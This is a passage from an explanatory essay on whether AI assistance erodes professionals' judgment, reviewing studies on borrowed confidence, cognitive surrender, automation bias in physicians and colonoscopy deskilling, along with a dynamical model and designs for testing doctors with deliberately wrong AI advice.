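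An examiner could test this explanation by showing her the conflicting sources behind an answer. If she immediately starts asking good questions, she lacked the cues. If she is just as uncritical as before, something else is the cause. If doctors in general caught as many errors in one fluent answer as in the same information set out source by source, missing cues would not explain much.

### Borrowed confidence

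People can also mistake access to information for knowledge of their own. In nine experiments, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people who had looked up explanations online then rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated things. Differences in time spent or material read did not account for the effect, which occurred even when the searches turned up nothing useful. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four further experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching.

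People may also adopt the confidence that an AI expresses. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the self-confidence of people who made decisions with an AI rose or fell in line with the AI's confidence, and this continued when they later worked alone. Matching the AI's confidence can be sensible while the AI is helping, if its confidence is well calibrated, but the AI's confidence is not evidence that the decisions people later make alone are right.

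*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or just read a fluent one. Koch also reports that people who solved logic problems with a language model scored about 3 points above a benchmark but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. This result doesn't show how well they would have judged themselves without the model.

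Overconfidence could instead make the doctor defer to the AI less. In another study that Koch discusses, people who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore AI advice they should have taken. If the AI leaves her too sure of her own first impressions, she may start overruling it when it is right.

People can borrow confidence from an AI within a single session, which affects their calibration. It is much less clear whether the effect lasts for weeks, which it would have to do to count as erosion. A good test would be to give two groups of doctors the same AI answers, with high stated confidence for one group and low for the other, then ask both to diagnose alone a month later. If both groups were equally sure of themselves, any borrowed confidence would have worn off.

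### Lost feedback

Suppose a doctor writes "pneumonia" in a draft note and the AI changes it to "clot" before she signs. The patient gets the right treatment, but if she doesn't notice the change, the doctor never learns that she was wrong.

Before she had the AI, she made 20 mistakes in every 100 cases, and seeing them kept her from being too sure. Now that the AI silently corrects her work, she sees 95 successes in every 100, and she would see the same 95 if her own accuracy had fallen to 70%. In that case, if she took the record as her own, she would be 95% confident when working alone but right only 70% of the time. More generally, Koch says that people who judge themselves by their results with AI lose the feedback that would show them how far they have declined.

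Bainbridge noticed the same problem in industrial plants. An automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so the operator sees no trend until the fault is too large to control. She also cited cases in which people who set up automatic equipment kept repeating the same kinds of error because they got too little feedback.

Correction can be useful, but it does harm when the AI corrects the doctor's draft without showing her. If the AI displayed her draft beside its own version, she would see mistakes she might otherwise never have discovered, and her calibration could improve. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people who received feedback as they worked also shifted their confidence less toward the AI's.

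If AI corrected people's mistakes without telling them, their sense of their own accuracy would drift only over many cases. A hospital could test whether this matters by showing some doctors every correction and hiding the corrections from others. If, a year later, both groups judged their own accuracy equally well on cases they handled without AI, silent correction would be a poor explanation for overconfidence.

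### Never learning to prize mastery

Ferdman thinks that people learn to value a skill as they acquire it. A mentor teaches the student how to do something and why it is worth doing well, and over the years the student comes to share that view. Someone who learns the skill only shallowly never comes to value it in this way, so he has little reason to improve and stays at that level. If enough people do the same, there will be few mentors left who care about the skill.

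This would change a person's epistemic identity, in particular what she values in knowledge. It is probably the slowest of these processes, and it threatens students more than the doctor. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skilled workers can evidently stay attached to a skill after a machine takes it over. The radiation oncology staff who worried about becoming "button-pushers" had also mostly learned their craft before the AI arrived.

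Ferdman's claim that people learn to prize a skill only through a long apprenticeship may be too strong, because people often admire skills they don't have. A child may take up the piano because she has heard someone play it beautifully, so she values mastery before she has any. Ferdman could answer that admiring a pianist is different from caring enough to practise for ten years, which is the kind of valuing a student needs. This is partly a factual question. If students who had always worked with AI chose to practise difficult diagnoses alone as often as earlier students did, they would have learned to prize the skill without the long apprenticeship.

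### Pressure to use the AI

A doctor who sees all these dangers may still be unable to avoid them. Ghosh and colleagues argue that using chatbots is becoming less of a free choice as employers and markets increasingly push people to use them. If the doctor's hospital expects her to see more patients because the AI saves time, she will fall behind if she works through cases herself. For this reason, Ferdman objects to treating deskilling as a personal failing. Borrowing another philosopher's phrase, she says people can't all be "virtuous superheroes" who resist whatever their surroundings encourage.

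Hospitals may respond by requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis. Bainbridge gives reasons to doubt that this would keep the doctor attentive. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw something absurd in asking operators to check the work of a machine that was installed because it did the job better than they did.

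Pressure can stop a doctor from exercising her judgment as soon as a hospital sets a new workload target, but any loss of her ability to judge would come later, through lack of practice or feedback. If the hospital halved her patient list for a month and she still approved all the AI output without reading it, pressure could not be the whole explanation.

### A mathematical model of the feedback

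These processes can reinforce one another. A doctor who knows less finds it harder to reason about a new case, and a doctor who reasons less picks up less knowledge. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, express feedback of this kind in equations. Their model has three variables:

- X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.
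- Y is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill that come from learning and experience.
- Z is the capability of machines.

X and Y use the scale of IQ tests, on which the average is 100. Without AI, they change each year at these rates:

dX/dt = μx + βxX + γxyY

dY/dt = μy + βyY + γyxX

The μ terms are constant inputs. The β terms are negative, so each ability tends to shrink without support, and the γ terms are positive, so each ability supports the other. With the values that Jolakoski and colleagues chose, the equations become:

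dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Both rates are zero when X is about 88 and Y is about 105. These levels serve as the baseline and are close to those the researchers assume for a 60-year-old.

AI enters by changing the two β and two γ coefficients. The size of the change depends on how the machine compares with C, a combined score for the person:

C = 100 + (X + Y − 200) ÷ 1.817

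R = Z ÷ C

H = R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

H is close to 0 when the machine is much weaker than the person, 0.5 when they are equal, and close to 1 when the machine is much stronger. Each coefficient changes by ωH, where ω sets the direction and maximum size of AI's effect on that coefficient. A tutor that made people reason while they learned would make ω positive for γyx, the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. A system that removed people's need to remember anything would make ω negative for βy.

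Machine capability grows according to its own equation:

ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z ÷ Zmax), where Zmax = K₀ + 0.220X + 0.312Y

Because ε is very small, the machine reaches its limit, Zmax, almost at once. That limit depends partly on human abilities and partly on K₀, which stands for everything else that makes machines capable.

The following run uses settings chosen for illustration and is not a forecast. It assumes that AI's only effect is to make βx up to a tenth more negative, so that reasoning fades slightly faster. It also assumes that the machine stays at 100, the highest level that Jolakoski and colleagues analyse. Their model has no variable for what a person achieves with AI, so the run adds the rule that the doctor submits the machine's answer whenever its score is higher than hers. Her aided performance is therefore the larger of C and Z.

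| Years with AI | Reasoning (X) | Knowledge (Y) | Unaided skill (C) | Aided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 88 | 105 | 96 | 96, as she has no AI |
| 5 | 84 | 103 | 93 | 100 |
| 10 | 82 | 101 | 91 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 98 | 88 | 100 |
| Once levels settle | 77 | 93 | 83 | 100 |

In this run, AI has no direct effect on her knowledge, but her knowledge still falls by 11 points because her weaker reasoning supports it less. This loss of knowledge then weakens her reasoning further. As she falls further behind the machine, H rises from 0.54 to 0.67, so the AI's effect on her grows. The machine's limit depends partly on X and Y, so K₀ has to rise from 48 to 54 to offset the human decline and keep the machine at 100.

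The result can reverse if AI also increases the coefficient that sets how much reasoning contributes to knowledge. If the maximum increase is more than 10%, the doctor's knowledge ends up above the baseline, and if it is more than about 19%, her reasoning does too. With other settings, the stable level disappears, or both abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle.

The model can produce all these outcomes, so researchers can't use it to predict which to expect until someone measures the ω values, which Jolakoski and colleagues chose themselves. They also chose coefficients that make the system take decades to settle, so the slow pace in the table is an assumption too. They assume that one scale can measure people and machines, and they leave out differences between individuals and professions. The model is more useful for showing that researchers need to measure whether people who learn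 with AI do more of the reasoning themselves or less. Jolakoski and colleagues propose estimating the ω values by following students or professionals who use AI over time, but they know of no record that covers several years.

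## Testing judgment with wrong AI advice

A hospital that recorded only its doctors' accuracy with AI help would miss a decline like the doctor's in that run of the model. A doctor who checks the AI's suggestions carefully and a doctor who copies them submit different diagnoses only when the AI is wrong.

An examiner can therefore make the AI give wrong advice on purpose and see whether the doctor notices. This test also allows for the fact that deferring to a reliable source is often sensible. If the AI is right in 95 cases out of 100, the doctor's agreement with it isn't evidence of poor judgment, unless she accepts a diagnosis that contradicts test results she could see.

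The test has to include right suggestions too, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) could barely do this. Their AI was right on 75% of trials, and they overrode it on about 30%, rejecting 39% of the wrong suggestions and 28% of the right ones. Because most suggestions were right, about two-thirds of the ones they overrode were right. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the advice made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting its mistakes.

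### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used three experiments on wrong AI advice, with 1,372 participants in total, to test what they call Tri-System Theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, intuitive System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the brain.

They distinguish two main ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, as they define it, a person delegates part of a problem but goes on thinking about it. In cognitive surrender, she adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of her own judgment. A doctor who asks for a list of possible diagnoses and works through it is offloading, and a doctor who reads "clot" and approves it is surrendering. (The usual, broader definition of offloading would cover both.)

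The experiments used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

In Study 1, 359 people tried seven such problems. A third had no AI, and the rest could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without AI got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to ChatGPT got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

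People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to it raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident. Those who said they trusted AI followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

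The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting answer by themselves. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people looked at it on 52.8% of those problems. If the AI made no difference when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points when they did. So of every 100 wrong answers people saw, they followed about 80, but only about 27 replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

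These results are good evidence that people adopt an AI's mistakes, but weaker evidence for Tri-System Theory, since people's accuracy would rise and fall with the AI's on any theory in which they sometimes take advice. Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from the answers people gave. Across the three experiments, people who had consulted a wrong AI followed it 73% of the time, which counted as surrender. They overrode it and got the problem right 20% of the time, which counted as offloading, and gave a different wrong answer 7% of the time. This measure would count someone as surrendering even if she had read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing. To distinguish her from someone who just copied the answer, researchers would have to record what people did before they answered, such as whether they tried to solve the problem themselves.

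### What the average hides

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, but their figures also allow an estimate for better and worse systems. Let p be the share of problems on which the AI is right. If people go on consulting and following it as they did in Study 1, then:

aided accuracy = 0.710p + 0.315(1 − p)

Average accuracy would equal the unaided 45.8% if the AI were right about 36% of the time (p ≈ 0.36), and any better AI would raise it. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would average 69%.

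That 69% barely reflects the failure to catch errors. If wrong AI answers did no harm, so that people still got 45.8% right when the AI erred, the average would be 69.7% instead of 69.0%. In 1,000 problems, the harm amounts to about seven extra mistakes, all among the 50 problems on which the AI was wrong. If the problems were diagnoses, about seven more patients would be misdiagnosed, but a hospital could easily mistake a change of 0.7 points for chance.

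The assumption that reliance stays fixed is probably false, because people who noticed that an AI was nearly always right would consult it more. Their average score would then be an even worse measure of judgment, since someone who copied every AI answer would score 95%.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the other two experiments, everyone had access to the AI except on one randomly chosen problem, which served as the no-AI baseline. In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right.

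The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Study 2 figures with AI include only people who consulted it at least twice, which makes the AI's effect look larger.

| Experiment | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
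| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Time pressure made people less accurate with and without AI, but they followed about as many of the AI's wrong answers under pressure (72%) as without it (75%). A hurried person with a working AI still did far better than an unhurried person without one, which helps explain why a busy doctor would rely on it.

Rewards and feedback helped people to discriminate. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, and they also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. Yet they also did much better without AI. A wrong answer still left them about 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points for people who had no rewards or feedback. (The no-AI scores come from a single problem per person, so the difference between those two gaps could be chance.)

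People in Study 3 also reported how sure they were of each answer. They were just as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A doctor with good resolution would have been less sure when the AI was wrong.

Shaw and Nave introduced rewards and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without rewards. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar topics, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In one experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The chatbot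 always argued against that answer.

Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 67% to give up their own correct answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's record made a detectable difference only when students got feedback. A doctor whose hospital rarely tells her how her patients turned out is in a similar position to the students who got none.

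Those students had some ability to recognize false arguments. In the first conversation of two earlier experiments, on questions where students were very sure of their answers, the chatbot persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues found no such difference when students were unsure to begin with. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to recognize that an argument is false.

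### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. Marcoccia and colleagues measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people by letting them decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

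In the first experiment, people could ask the model each question. In the next three, they could ask to see one of its recorded answers, and in Study 4 a recorded answer appeared automatically. Some people in Studies 2 to 4 gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and their pay didn't change if they declined to answer. The table gives percentages.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
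|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Study 2, with money | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Study 3 | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Study 3, with money | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Study 4 | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| Study 4, with money | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without money at stake, people who had the AI got about 9% of the questions right on average, compared with 27.5% for people who didn't. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, confidence averaged 76% among people with the AI and 30% among people without it.

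The drop in right answers means that some people gave up answers that they knew or could have guessed. The few right answers that remained may also have come from the AI, because two of its 18 recorded answers contain something that the researchers' answer key accepts. One calls a green turtle green, and the other describes the team's red and white uniform as white with blue trim. Someone who copied every recorded answer could therefore have scored about 11%.

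Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline questions more often, but that this effect would be smaller when they had AI. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it, because the effect of money did not differ reliably with and without AI. In Study 4, for example, money raised the share of declined questions by 5 percentage points without AI and 6 with it.

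We can also use the payments in Study 4 to calculate how much money the AI cost people. Without it, they got 27.1% of the questions right and declined 39.3%, which leaves 33.6% wrong. They gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they lost an average of 0.65 cents per question. With the AI, they got 14.3% right, declined 7.1% and got 78.6% wrong, for an average loss of 6.4 cents, about ten times as much.

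This calculation assumes that "right" means right out of all six questions, which is the natural reading of the researchers' scoring description. If they counted only the questions people answered, the losses would be 2.8 and 6.6 cents. On either reading, both groups would have done better to answer nothing. About 45% of the answers given by people without AI were right, fairly close to the 50% needed to break even when gains and losses are equal. Among people with AI, 15% of the answers given were right.

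### Whether people were unwilling or unable

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's "willingness, not capacity". They reason that people must still have been able to judge for themselves because they did better when money was at stake. Study 4 partly supports this conclusion. In Studies 2 and 3, people with money at stake asked for fewer AI answers, so they may have done better only because they saw fewer wrong ones. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's answer, and putting money at stake still doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

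But the reward closed only about a third of the gap in right answers and less than a sixth of the gap in declined questions. Perhaps 10 cents was too little to make people try. Or perhaps many of them couldn't tell that anything was wrong once they saw a fluent answer, in which case a larger reward wouldn't have helped much.

The confidence ratings support the second explanation. In Study 2, people who had both the AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. That is above the 50% threshold, so at that level of confidence they should have answered. They mostly misjudged how much they knew, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students did on the misleading questions, rather than answering when they knew they should hold back.

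The participants' deference may also well have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But the participants had no way to know that, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to believe its answers.

They are probably right that nobody lost any capacity. They assigned people to the two groups at random, so both began with about the same abilities, and answering six questions about films is unlikely to have damaged anyone's. This is a simpler reason to accept their conclusion than the effect of money.

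### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A trial with physicians found an effect similar to the one with film trivia. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

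Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the flawed recommendations were wrong in only three of the six cases, the effect on those three was probably about twice as large.

No physician in the trial worked without AI, however, so the gap combines any harm from the wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that correct ones would have given. If the physicians would have scored 73% alone, the flawed recommendations did them no harm overall. Shaw and Nave could show that wrong AI advice is worse than none only because they also tested people without AI.

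Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A doctor with fifteen years' practice would probably do better than a student on such a test, but she could still make many mistakes.

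### What a single session can't show

Each of these experiments took place in one sitting. They show how people respond to a wrong answer, but people who accept one may still have the judgment to reject it and not be using it. To find erosion, researchers would have to test people in the same way before and after months of using AI, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. In a Capitol Forum interview (*Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026), Nave said he thought people could well lose some of their capacity to judge, but that "it's not going to happen overnight". Regular use might instead improve people's judgment if they learned where their AI tends to go wrong.

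The choice of questions also limits how widely these results apply. Shaw and Nave used problems where the intuitive answer is wrong, and the chatbot then confirmed that answer, so people had two reasons to give it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about things hardly anyone knows, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI's answers against. By contrast, doctors usually know much more about their patients.

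Quiz players, who also know a lot about their subject, were rarely misled. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that started with the right answer switched to an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. That figure seems to include occasions when the AI agreed with the team, so it would understate how often wrong advice misled them. Teams more often ignored an AI that could have corrected them. When two AIs gave the same wrong answer, more than 10% of teams that had been right switched to it.

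The AIs in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. Shaw and Nave's was wrong half the time, and Step 3.5 Flash was almost always wrong, on questions that stronger models often got right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. The effect could well be larger, because people would have better reason to trust the AI.

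### Running the test

A hospital could use past or simulated cases to test how its doctors respond to wrong AI advice. It should never plant errors in the care of real patients.

1. Collect past cases that resemble the doctor's own work, that she hasn't seen, and in which the hospital later established the diagnosis.
2. Find cases in which the AI made a mistake. Its real mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too easy or too strange. Ask two other doctors to confirm that the notes contain enough information to reveal each mistake, since nobody can be blamed for missing one that was undetectable.
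3. Mix these with cases in which the AI was right, in random order. Show all of its suggestions in the format that the doctor sees at work. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded 42% of students in conversation and 17% with a one-line hint, so the format can change the result.
4. Tell her that some of the suggestions are wrong, but not how many, and give her no feedback until the end. Then go through the cases with her so that she doesn't leave believing something false.
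5. Ask for a diagnosis and a confidence rating in every case, and let her answer "I can't say yet" and name the test that she would order next.
6. Include some similar cases with no suggestion at all, to find out how she does alone.

The examiner must also choose whether the doctor gives her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. If she does, the examiner can tell whether a wrong suggestion changed a right answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can infer whether she relied on it. But writing down a diagnosis first makes her think in a way she may not on the ward, where the AI's list is already on the screen. The best compromise is to have her answer first in half of the cases and see the AI's answer first in the other half. If she catches far more of the AI's mistakes when she answers first, she has the knowledge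 to catch them but doesn't use it in her usual routine.

Another choice is how many suggestions should be wrong. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a realistic test with 50 mistakes would take 1,000 cases. Making half of the suggestions wrong would cut this to 100, but she would soon be on her guard. She would then probably look more vigilant than she is on the ward, because mistakes there are rare and, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can't stay alert for rare events. With one wrong suggestion in four, the test would need 200 cases, which she could do over several weeks.

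Suppose she rejects 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions and 9 of the 150 right ones. She has caught 60% of the mistakes and rejected only 6% of the good advice. A colleague who rejects 30 of the wrong suggestions and 90 of the right ones also catches 60% of the mistakes, but he rejects 60% of the good advice too, so he can't tell good advice from bad. The examiner should therefore always report both the share of wrong suggestions rejected and the share of right ones rejected. If she answers "I can't say yet" to a wrong suggestion, that should count as a catch, because it would keep her from acting on the mistake.

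Even 50 mistakes give only a rough estimate. For a catch rate of 60%, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.14

Her true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Comparing two such tests is less certain, with a margin of about 19 points, so a fall from 60% to 45% over three years could be chance. To cut the margin for a single test to 5 points, she would have to face nearly 370 mistakes. The test can therefore detect a large decline in one doctor's judgment but not a modest one. It works better for a whole department, where 20 doctors would face 1,000 mistakes between them. The margin would be somewhat wider than that number suggests, because doctors differ and some cases are harder than others.

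The second test should use mistakes that are about as hard to spot as those in the first, even if the hospital has since installed a better AI.

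## Testing judgment after the AI is taken away

A doctor who can spot the AI's mistakes may still struggle to diagnose patients without it, because it's easier to criticise a list of diagnoses than to draw one up. To find out what she can do alone, an examiner has to take the AI away. But counting how many diagnoses she gets right in a week without it would reveal little by itself. If she got 74 in 100 right, she might have done no better before the AI arrived, or that week's patients might have been unusually hard to diagnose.

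### What the test needs

The examiner needs the doctor's unaided score from before she used the AI, and a comparison group of similar doctors who went without it over the same period. For example, hospitals could test two groups of doctors without AI, give the AI to one group, and test both groups unaided again a year later.

| | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who used the AI | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
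| Doctors who did not | 80% | 79% | −1 point |

The estimated effect of the AI is the difference between the two changes:

(74 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −5 points

The comparison group's score fell by a point for reasons other than the AI. Those reasons presumably lowered the AI users' score by a point too, which leaves five points of their decline to attribute to the AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups' scores would have changed equally without the AI, which is most plausible if a lottery decided who got it. If the hospitals gave it to their busiest wards, the extra work there could account for the five points.

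Skills do drift for reasons unrelated to AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received an AI polyp detector with 97 that did not. The rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The estimated benefit is therefore 4.9 percentage points, the 4.2-point rise plus the 0.7-point fall. The trial tested how much AI helps while it is available, so it doesn't show whether anyone lost skill. But someone who saw a fall like the one at the facilities without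 AI in unaided work after AI arrived might easily blame the AI.

A real effect of five points is hard to distinguish from chance. If each group had 20 doctors and each doctor diagnosed 50 cases per test, the 95% margin of error would be about five points, even if every diagnosis were independent. The comparison doctors must also go without AI. If half of them consult a chatbot on their phones, the study will probably underestimate the effect.

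The examiner should test the doctor at least twice after removing the AI. On the first day she may do badly because she has to find test results that the AI used to summarise for her, and she may be back to normal within a week. A deficit that is still there two months later is much better evidence of erosion. However, if she treats patients without AI during those months, she is also practising, so the later test may miss a skill that she had lost and quickly regained. A hospital whose AI could crash without warning should care about both results, because a crash would give the doctor no time to readjust before treating patients without it.

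The test also has to require judgment. It could give her the notes of a breathless patient, ask how likely a clot is, and let her answer "I can't say yet", then show her a new test result and ask again. Asking her to list the symptoms of a clot would mostly test her memory. The examiner could score her confidence against what the patient turned out to have, and check whether she changed her estimate by about as much as the new result warranted.

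### Experts who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill after using AI comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

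Before they had the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. With more patients to examine, the endoscopists may have hurried, and the patients may also have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,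 points out that the study doesn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Zhou also thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustments.

The results from the days with AI suggest that a change in the patients might explain the whole drop. On those days the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this AI system raised detection by about a fifth. If it did the same in Poland, endoscopists who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2), which is below the 22.4% that the Polish endoscopists actually found when working without AI.

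This calculation is inconclusive because each of the two percentages has a margin of error of about three points and the AI may have helped less in Poland than in the trial. The detection rate also fell in every group when patients were sorted by their reason for the examination, which makes it somewhat less likely that a change in the mix of patients explains the drop. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that AI may look helpful in trials partly because using it makes the same doctors perform worse when it is off.

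They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it had been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6%. But regression alone should have improved the centres with the lowest rates, and they got slightly worse.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have kept the skill but used it less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. For example, an endoscopist might look a little less carefully when they know the AI will be back the next day.

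*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a true withdrawal test. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

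| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's rate differed reliably from its starting rate. The less experienced group's rate was still higher than at the start, but mostly because the three members with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The gain nearly disappears in an analysis that adjusts for which endoscopist did each examination.

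For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. That excludes a drop as large as the six points in Poland. But the Polish interval starts at a decline of 1.6 points, so both studies are compatible with a true decline of three or four.

The experienced endoscopists in Norway also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they didn't rely on it and reliance couldn't have harmed their performance. The less experienced ones were still learning, and their colonoscopies after AI took place on average 17 months later than those before it. They might have improved over those months if they had never had AI, but the study has no comparison group of trainees who never had it.

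Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. Any harm might then fade once the AI is gone, in which case it wouldn't be erosion. This is plausible, but to test it researchers would have to follow the same endoscopists first on AI-free days and then after the AI is removed.

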